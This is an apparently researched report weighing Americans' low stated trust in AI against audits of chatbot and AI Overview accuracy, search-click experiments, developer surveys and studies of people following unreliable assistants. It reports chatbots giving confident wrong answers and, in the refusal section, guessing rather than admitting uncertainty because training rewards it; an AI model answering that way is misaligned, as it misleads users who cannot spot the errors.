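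The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost points, while false or misleading statements accounted for about 5 points out of every 100 available. For completeness, which covers the key steps and warnings a patient should hear, the summaries earned only 22%.

More worryingly, for the 2,065 questions where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22% of the summaries made at least one such claim. The summaries did better in emergencies, directing people to care with appropriate urgency in 95% of the relevant cases.

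*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reported that major AI models failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. These failures can include partial answers and refusals, so the share of false answers may be lower. The British consumer group Which? found that chatbots did better on simpler money questions whose answers were easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth.

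### Wrong answers and refusals

A tool that declines to answer is less useful than one that answers correctly, but it doesn't mislead anyone. A single accuracy score can fail to distinguish declined answers from wrong ones. Suppose one chatbot answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 90 right, while another declines 20, answers 80 and gets 78 right. The first has the higher score but gives ten wrong answers, while the second gives two. The second is right in 97.5% of the answers it gives.

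OpenAI designed SimpleQA to count refusals separately from wrong answers, but the figures in The Star don't show how often Google's summaries declined to answer. In the EBU audit, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The audit report says NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found that chatbots' refusal rate on news topics fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, while their rate of false information nearly doubled. The report also cites OpenAI researchers who blame how companies train and test models, because a guess can earn points but admitting uncertainty can't.

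### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Date of answers | Questions | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 30 news questions to four free assistants | Journalists | 20% had a significant accuracy problem; 45% had a significant problem of any kind; 81% had any flaw |
| The Star | October 2025 and February 2026 | 4,326 short factual questions to AI Overviews | Oumi's AI system | 15% wrong, then 9% |
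| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending searches with AI Overviews | AI model, with human checks | 11% of claims lacked support in the cited pages; 4% conflicted with them |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,611 health questions to AI Overviews | AI model using physicians' criteria | 22% made an error that physicians had named in advance |
| Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | Voting questions to seven AI products | Dewey Square Group | 13.9% wrong or outdated; 5.9% could mislead a voter |

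Some of the spread comes from what the judges counted. The EBU's 20%, 45% and 81% all describe the same answers.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of the summaries contained at least one such claim, because a typical summary made about 13 claims. A reader who wants every claim in a summary to be supported will therefore be disappointed far more often than 11% of the time.

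Harder questions produce more errors. Two of these studies tested health questions on the same Google product. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported 95% of the health claims, while Agnoli and colleagues found about 57%. Xu's study had only 74 health summaries, all from trending searches. Agnoli's study used longer questions, with a median length of 31 words, and many were about complicated cases. It also used a stricter checking program, but the 57% already includes a correction for that.

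Models answer more accurately when they can search the web. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without web search, and Google said that AI Overviews, which search first, were more accurate. None of these studies compared free and paid versions of the same product on the same questions. The EBU chose free versions because most people probably use them.

### The closest measure of everyday research

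In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% had used AI for "researching topics they are curious about." The study by Xu and colleagues comes closest to that use. It used searches that many Americans were making, on 19 kinds of topics, and its dates include the five days of Quinnipiac's interviews. But half of the searches were about sports, and trending searches leave out the unusual, private questions that people also ask chatbots. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may not have counted search summaries as AI tools.

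Unlike the other study, Oumi's test measured whether answers were true, but it used trivia questions that few people would look up. Although the methods differed, about nine in ten short answers were right in Oumi's test, and about nine in ten claims were backed by a source in the other study. "Most of the time" is a good description of how often an AI tool that searches the web answers simple factual questions correctly.

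Much of what people ask AI has no right answer, however. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings or general opinions. It identified only 12 responses with factual claims, and nine of those contained an error, typically a number that was slightly off or an invented book title attributed to a real author. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate that a long, chatty answer has many chances to get a detail wrong.

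### Whether users can spot the errors

Wrong answers matter more because they usually look like right ones. The broadcasters in the EBU audit complained that the assistants used the same assured tone whether they were right or wrong, and rarely said when the answer was unknown. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that models had become better at recalling facts but still gave "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates." It also warned that people follow bad advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs of error.

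In March 2025, a year before the poll, researchers at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and seldom expressed doubt.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how accurate an AI health summary was and how well its sources supported it. Summaries without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40% and 39%). One possible reason is that the model writes the answer from what it learned in training and then finds links to match. Agnoli and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people trusted AI answers more when they came with citations, so citations may raise trust without improving accuracy.

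A link is still useful to someone who opens it and finds the fact there. But according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), only about one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In Oumi's February test, more than half of the correct answers had links that didn't fully support them, so even a careful reader would often be unable to confirm a correct answer by checking its links.

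Knowing the subject helps more. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes an expert on Italian comics who kept testing the chatbot until it invented something. Two other users, given a choice of answers, picked the one with the most mistakes, and one user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. People tend to look things up because they don't know them, so most users are more like those who misjudged the answers than like the expert. The EBU report cites a survey in which only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

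But people who can't spot individual errors don't always end up misinformed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. On all four issues studied, both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount.

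Someone who distrusts chatbots and uses a search engine instead is not necessarily safer from false information, because search engines also make mistakes, sometimes more of them. NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries above search results.

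### How far the 76% are justified

"Hardly ever" is too low an estimate of accuracy, and none of these audits supports it for factual questions. Even in the financial test with the 57% failure rate, the models answered more than four in ten questions correctly. The 27% who chose "hardly ever" either underestimate AI or meant something other than how often it is right.

The 49% who said "only some of the time" are harder to judge. If they meant that AI is right less than half the time, they were also too pessimistic, at least about simple facts. If they meant that they would check an answer before accepting it, the evidence largely supports them, because roughly one answer in ten is wrong and the wrong ones are hard to recognize.

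The right amount of caution depends on the use. Someone who wonders why cats purr can reasonably accept an AI answer, since it is probably right and little depends on it. The 20% of adults who had used AI for medical advice have more reason to be careful, because a summary can leave out the most important warning even if everything in it is true. Answers about voting deadlines, benefit rules and breaking news also call for caution, because the facts change and an outdated answer looks the same as a current one.

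High trust can also be misplaced. The 18% who said they could trust AI "most of the time" fairly described its record on simple facts. The 3% who said "almost all of the time" overestimated its accuracy, unless they ask only easy questions.

Accuracy audits also don't cover fake photos and videos. A respondent who had those in mind could reasonably report low trust even if chatbots are right nine times in ten.

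### Why trust might not follow accuracy

Trust stayed flat between April 2025 and March 2026, while Google's summaries, at least, became more accurate, rising from 85% in October to 91% in February. Even respondents who judged that accuracy correctly might have given the same answer in both months, because both figures fit "most of the time."

An ordinary user also couldn't have noticed the improvement. At those rates, someone who asks ten questions a week would get an average of 1.5 wrong answers a week before the change and 0.9 after it. To be reasonably sure that the difference wasn't luck, the user would have to check about 220 answers from each period, which few people do. Removing errors that nobody noticed can't raise trust, because those errors hadn't lowered it.

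The trend also depended on the subject. NewsGuard's results suggest that between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots became more likely to repeat false news stories as they stopped declining to answer. Meanwhile, the links in Google's summaries became less helpful for checking them. People who paid close attention to news or sources could have had good reason to become warier.

People who never use AI depend on what others tell them about it, and the news is more likely to cover AI's wrong answers than its right ones. If this partly explains the low trust, trust may rise slowly as more people use AI themselves. AP-NORC's finding that confidence in AI's information grew between 2024 and 2026 would fit this explanation, but no survey has followed the same people long enough to test it.

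## Why people use information they do not trust

Jaiswal's "contradiction," in the Quinnipiac University Poll's 2026 release, and O'Neill's "healthy amount of skepticism" a year earlier are comments on almost the same trust figures. O'Neill did have one big worry in the Quinnipiac University Poll's 2025 release. People were using chatbots for research, and chatbots are "text generators, not search engines" that nobody designed to judge whether their text is correct. (The worry has lost some of its force, since leading chatbots can now search the web before they answer.)

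For Jaiswal to be right, the same people must both use AI and distrust it, as nearly half of adults did in 2025. Their reports of low trust must also express real doubt and not just caution. And they must accept what AI produces when they use it for research, because someone can distrust an answer and still use it as a lead to follow up without contradiction.

O'Neill's reading holds only if skeptics act on their doubts, either by checking answers or by not using AI for important questions. If they do neither, telling a pollster that they distrust AI doesn't protect them from wrong answers.

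Both interpretations therefore depend on what people do after reading an answer. At least five explanations could account for why people use a source they doubt, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| People check the answers | They open sources or test the output |
| The stakes are low | They use AI for trivial questions and avoid it for important ones |
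| AI saves time despite its errors | They find information harder to get without it |
| Search engines show AI by default, or employers expect people to use it | Use depends on where AI appears more than on trust |
| People doubt AI in general but accept the answer in front of them | They follow advice from an AI system they rate as unreliable |

### When checking is worth the time

Checking takes time, so skipping it can be sensible even for someone who doubts the answer. Suppose that one AI answer in ten is wrong and that a two-minute check catches every error. A check then prevents a mistake one time in ten, so it pays when:

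0.10 × cost of a missed error > 2 minutes

Dividing both sides by 0.10 gives 20 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would lose more than 20 minutes beyond the time needed to fix an error caught beforehand. A wrong answer about a shop's opening hours could waste a 40-minute drive, so it is worth spending two minutes on the shop's own website. Checking why cats purr is not worthwhile by this measure, because a wrong answer would waste no time.

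More generally, a check breaks even when the time lost to an error equals the time the check takes divided by the product of the error rate and the share of errors the check catches.

| Error rate | Length of check | Errors caught | Checking pays if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 minutes | All | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 2 minutes | Half | 40 minutes |
| 10% | 10 minutes | All | 100 minutes |
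| 22% | 2 minutes | All | 9 minutes |
| 1% | 2 minutes | All | 200 minutes |

Checking an answer can realistically take ten minutes when the links under it don't support it and the user has to search from scratch. Of Google's health summaries, 22% contained an error that physicians had named in advance. As AI gets more accurate, checking finds errors less often, so people may reasonably check less even if their stated trust never changes.

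Users can also choose which answers to check. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and six of those look odd, as in the earlier example, checking an odd answer saves time whenever a mistake would waste more than two minutes. Checking one of the other 94 saves time on average only if a mistake would waste more than 47 minutes. A careful skeptic might therefore check very few answers, so a low rate of checking doesn't by itself show carelessness.

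### Do people check what they read in search results?

It is hard to find out how often the public checks AI answers. Quinnipiac didn't ask about it. Reeves reported that about one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, but that figure is based on self-reports rather than observed behavior. Conversation records don't settle the question either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out in its 2026 discussion of user scrutiny that these records show what people type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions.

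Search is easier to study, because software can record which pages people open. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used a month of browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when none appeared. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

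Google called the method "flawed" and the set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. One real weakness is that the researchers reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so they will have misclassified some pages. Another is that summaries tend to appear for questions and longer searches, and people might click on fewer results for those anyway.

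The Pew team addressed that second problem in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They used the same data but controlled for the length of the search, whether it was a question, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and each person's own habits. The differences in clicking and in ending the session remained. They still made no claim about cause, since they had only observed people's behavior.

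An experiment from early 2026 does establish cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them run a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. It removed the AI summaries for 374 and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

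| Searches that would trigger an AI summary | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |

The summaries reduced outside clicks by 38%. Where Google would not have shown a summary anyway, the two groups behaved almost identically, as they should have if the summaries caused the difference. (In a later article for ProMarket, the researchers put the reduction at 39.8%.)

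In 18 of every 100 such searches, people skipped the outside websites because a summary was there. If people generally used summaries as leads to verify, the summaries wouldn't keep so many of them from opening a source. Still, they may not have believed every summary, and a click isn't always a check, since people also click to read more or buy something. They could also check an answer by searching again, which neither study counted as a click.

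At the start, Agarwal and Sen also asked participants to rate their trust in AI-generated information online from 1 to 5. Removing the summaries added 0.19 clicks per search among people who had answered 3 or lower, and 0.27 among those who had answered 4 or 5. The difference of 0.08 is within its margin of error of about 0.11. The summaries still replaced some website visits among the less trusting people, though the experiment can't rule out a noticeably smaller effect for them than for the others.

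When summaries were on the page, the more trusting group clicked about 0.1 fewer times per search than the less trusting group, a gap too large to be chance. Low trust seems to make people somewhat more willing to look further, which gives O'Neill a little support, but it doesn't make most of them check.

### Developers can test the answer

Software developers are a good comparison because they use AI heavily and can often check its output within minutes by running the code.

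For its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, asked them how much they trusted the output of AI tools in their work. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries.

| Answer (14,304 respondents) | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
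| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure or don't use AI | 1% |

About four in five trusted AI only if they could check the output or the task wasn't too important. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. A developer who takes the sensible approach of trusting AI when the output is easy to verify could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they trust it "only some of the time."

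Developers' use of AI fits these answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used AI coding assistants or agents used them daily. When developing with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where an error reaches customers. 16% said they were visiting Stack Overflow more often to check the sources of AI answers, while 64% were visiting less often for simple questions.

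Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 figures for trust in AI's output aren't comparable, though the company announced a jump from 31% to 87%. The 87% counts everyone who chose any of the four answers beginning "I trust it," including those who trust it only for low-risk tasks. The 2025 survey asked about trust in accuracy and offered different answers.

A year before the Quinnipiac poll, developers had seemed just as contradictory as the general public. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reported that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, while the share using or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84%. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reported that active distrust rose from 31% to 46%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mentions changes to the answer options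 between those years, so the fall in trust may be smaller than it looks. Most of the apparent contradiction went away once Stack Overflow offered conditional answers, which were not among Quinnipiac's four options.

The developers surveyed chose to take part, and Our World in Data cautions that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers in general. More importantly, the comparison doesn't carry over to most of Quinnipiac's respondents. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War can't check the answer by running it, as a developer can with code. The developers show that people can comfortably use AI heavily while trusting it little when its output is easy to check, which isn't the case for most research.

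### Saving AI for questions that don't matter

The most common use of AI in Quinnipiac's March poll was for "topics you are curious about." This fits the idea that people use AI when little is at stake, since a wrong answer to a question asked out of curiosity rarely does much harm. Under the 20-minute rule, most of these answers are not worth checking, so it is reasonable to use them despite having doubts.

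However, 20% of adults had used AI for medical advice and 15% for personal advice, or about 29% and 22% of those who named any use. These figures should be lower if Americans avoided using AI for serious questions.

Most of the people who asked AI for medical advice probably had low trust in it, as most AI users do, though the poll doesn't show how many did.

Some people turn to AI for serious questions because the alternatives are expensive. *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, quotes focus groups the project held. One uninsured woman in North Carolina had sent ChatGPT pictures of her freckles and asked it whether her symptoms called for a doctor. Her other option was to phone her mother, who would tell her to look it up on Google or WebMD. An uninsured man in Arizona used AI to research diabetes for his mother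 and his partner. For people who can't afford a doctor, a source they only half trust may still be the best free one available.

Difficulty paying for a doctor is unlikely to be the main reason nationally. In Quinnipiac's poll, 37% of people in households earning over $200,000 had used AI for medical advice, compared with 17% in households earning under $50,000. That gap is probably too wide to be chance. The people best able to pay for a doctor were the most likely to ask AI. They were also the income group that trusted AI most, so their use of it is less puzzling than it would be in a group that mostly answered "hardly ever" when asked about trust.

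Low stakes therefore explain much of the research people do with AI out of curiosity and some of developers' use of it. They don't explain medical use, unless people ask AI about minor complaints and take serious ones to a doctor, which the poll didn't measure.

### Time saved

An unreliable tool can still save time. Suppose that researching a question without AI takes 15 minutes. An AI answer takes one minute and checking it takes two, and if the check turns up an error the user does the full 15 minutes of research after all. With a 10% error rate the average time is:

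1 + 2 + 0.10 × 15 = 4.5 minutes

AI would save time at any error rate below 80%, because 3 + 0.80 × 15 = 15. A person could therefore tell a pollster that AI is "hardly ever" trustworthy and still save time by using it every day. This is true only if they can check its answers quickly and reliably, which developers often can and people researching an unfamiliar subject often can't.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. How knowledgeable a source seemed shaped their trust, while its "social affordances," roughly how easy it was to approach, shaped their reliance. For example, a student with a question at midnight might ask a chatbot because it is easier to reach than a professor, even if the professor knows far more.

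Search summaries, however, don't seem to save people much effort. If they did, the participants who lost them in Agarwal and Sen's experiment should have noticed, but over 95% of people in each group either saw no change in their search pages or weren't sure. After two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find nearly the same. They also searched about as often.

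People who lost the summaries still had a good alternative in Google's ordinary results. A person who lost access to a chatbot might miss it more, but Agarwal and Sen didn't test that. Developers also keep using AI, even though The Decoder reports that most spend more time than they expected fixing the code it writes. Either the tools still save time overall or developers have other reasons to use them.

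### AI that people did not ask for

Many people encounter AI answers without choosing to. In Pew Research Center's browsing data, 58% of adults made at least one search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary. The following month, 37% of adults told Quinnipiac they had used AI for research at some point. If both samples represent the country, at least 21% of adults received an AI summary in March but did not report ever using AI for research. Some of them probably scrolled past the summary or didn't count reading it as using AI.

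Summaries have since become more common, appearing on about 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment in January and February 2026. The exact increase is uncertain because the two studies covered different kinds of users.

When Google's summary was at the top of the page, removing it raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When it was lower down, removing it made almost no difference (0.68 and 0.69). Agarwal and Sen didn't choose the positions at random, so the searches in each group may have differed. Still, people seem to read what comes first and often stop there, whatever they think of AI in general.

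People accept a short AI answer above familiar results far more readily than a search page that is all AI. The participants whom the extension sent to AI Mode dropped out at a much higher rate than the other groups, and many installed other software to get around it. Those who stayed rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it about a point lower on a five-point scale than the other groups did.

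Participants' trust also did not change after two weeks of seeing more or less AI in their searches, and the three groups did not differ meaningfully at the end. Encountering AI by default can apparently raise use without raising trust, at least in the short run. That fits Quinnipiac's results from 2025 and 2026, although people who had opened a chatbot on purpose were probably more likely to answer "yes" to its question about AI tools.

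Pressure at work is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In March 2026, 49% of white-collar workers and 18% of blue-collar workers told Quinnipiac they were using AI to help do their jobs. A year earlier, 39% of employed people said they were learning new skills to be more productive with AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 79% of respondents who wanted to learn something new wanted AI skills, which the company attributes to people being told to adopt AI or fall behind. None of these questions measured whether employers required or expected AI use. Pressure at work also can't account for much of the headline figure, since few employers require staff to research topics they are curious about.

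### Following advice from a source one distrusts

Experiments can measure trust and reliance in the same people, which no poll has done. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. In the first of its four experiments, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. The questions were hard enough that the students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

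Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time with some students, half the time with others and never with the rest. After every conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's original choice.

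| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Reliability rating (1 to 7) | Students who switched to its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Students who had just watched the assistant get all four questions wrong still sided with it 61% of the time. They knew it had often been wrong, rating how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the assistant was still persuading people. The conversations lasted a little over a minute on average.

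Trust mattered, since students followed the reliable assistant far more than the unreliable one. But they still relied a lot on an assistant they had little trust in.

The students' confidence in their own answers seems to have mattered a great deal. They had answered the first four questions with high confidence, 91% on average, and by the fourth, only 35% gave in when the always-wrong assistant disagreed with them. They had been unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21%, and the share who gave in went back up to 61%. People mostly research things they don't already know, so their ordinary questions to a chatbot are more like the fifth question than the fourth.

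Following an adviser one doubts can be rational. Someone who would otherwise guess between two answers does better by following any adviser who is right more than half the time. A student who thought the assistant had been unlucky, or was weak on one topic, could reasonably have listened to it on another. But the assistant did worse than a coin toss, and when an assistant is always wrong, the best response is to choose the opposite answer.

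The students received the correct answer each time, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. The second experiment also tested people without that feedback, and only those who received it learned whom to trust. Without feedback, Jones and colleagues found, people followed an assistant 48% of the time when it had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had always been right. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. These are lower than in the first experiment, probably because some of the later tests ended on a question that participants felt sure about.

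This suggests that skepticism alone does not protect people. A Quinnipiac respondent who says they trust AI "only some of the time" may be right in general but still unable to tell when to trust it, because nothing in a particular answer shows whether it is reliable.

In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the result doesn't mean people prefer a chatbot to a doctor. But it fits the interviews with students who relied on AI more than they trusted it.

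There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The participants in the first two experiments were American undergraduates with nothing to lose by being wrong. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, an instruction ordinary chatbots don't have when they answer simple questions. Students also gave their ratings after learning whether the assistant was right in the fifth conversation, so some may have trusted it a little more when they switched than their ratings suggest.

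*PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each with its evidence. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a plain one. They reported trusting the AI less with the detailed interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly. This suggests that lowering people's trust in an AI doesn't automatically make them rely on it less, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate drop in reliance.

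The form of an answer may help explain why people accept it. A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), highlights research in which an explanation made people rely more on an AI answer, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanation contradicted itself. Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, and people read the explanation just when they would need to recall their general doubts. *The Decision to Verify* cites an earlier experiment in which people who had used ChatGPT to find information reported more trust than people who had used Google, even though ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent.

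### Social media did this first

Many Americans were already getting news from a source they distrusted in 2018. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 68% of adults got news on social media at least occasionally, and 57% of those people, or about 39% of all adults, expected the news they saw there to be largely inaccurate.

"Largely inaccurate" is a harsher judgment than most of Quinnipiac's respondents made about AI. It is closer to "hardly ever" trusting AI than to trusting it "only some of the time," and only about 10% of adults in 2025 both used AI and said they could hardly ever trust it. By this measure, the gap between use and trust was wider for social media.

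When Pew asked people what they liked about getting news this way, they most often named convenience. More said it had helped them understand current events (36%) than said it had confused them (15%), and about half said it made little difference. Similarly, in Pew's 2026 survey, far more chatbot users thought chatbots had left them better informed than worse informed.

Much of the news on social media reaches people who opened the app for something else. AI summaries above search results also reach people who didn't seek them out, whereas people have to choose to use a chatbot. But sources are harder to judge in an AI answer than on social media. A post usually carries the name of whoever wrote or shared it, so a reader can trust one account and ignore another. An AI answer combines its sources into one text, so a reader has to open the links to tell which sources are reliable.

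The comparison shows that the pattern Quinnipiac found isn't unique to AI, and that low trust isn't a sign that people are about to stop using AI. It doesn't show that using distrusted information is wise.

### Does "contradiction" survive?

A person can sensibly use AI for research while trusting it only some of the time, as most of the developers appear to do. Regularly relying on AI while hardly ever trusting it would be closer to a contradiction, but this is rare. In 2025, about 7% of those who used AI tools very often said they could hardly ever trust it, and they made up around 1% of all adults.

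People express doubts when asked about AI in general, but those doubts fade when they have an answer in front of them. People who click on fewer sources when an AI summary appears, or who switch sides after a one-minute chat with an assistant that has been wrong four times in a row, show little hesitation. Jaiswal's broader description, that Americans are adopting AI with "deep hesitation," is therefore less accurate than it sounds.

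That is also a problem for O'Neill's reading. Skepticism is healthy for a developer who runs the code before using it. It hardly matters for curiosity research, because the stakes are low and checking often isn't worth two minutes. It would matter most for medical, financial and legal questions, where evidence that skeptics check the answers is missing. The experiments suggest that people who don't know the subject, and don't find out afterwards who was right, will follow a wrong answer about as readily as a right one.

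A pollster could test this fairly cheaply by asking about behavior instead of attitudes. The pollster would ask respondents what they last looked up with AI, whether they checked the answer and whether they acted on it. If people with low trust checked more often than people with high trust, especially on serious questions, O'Neill would be right to feel reassured.
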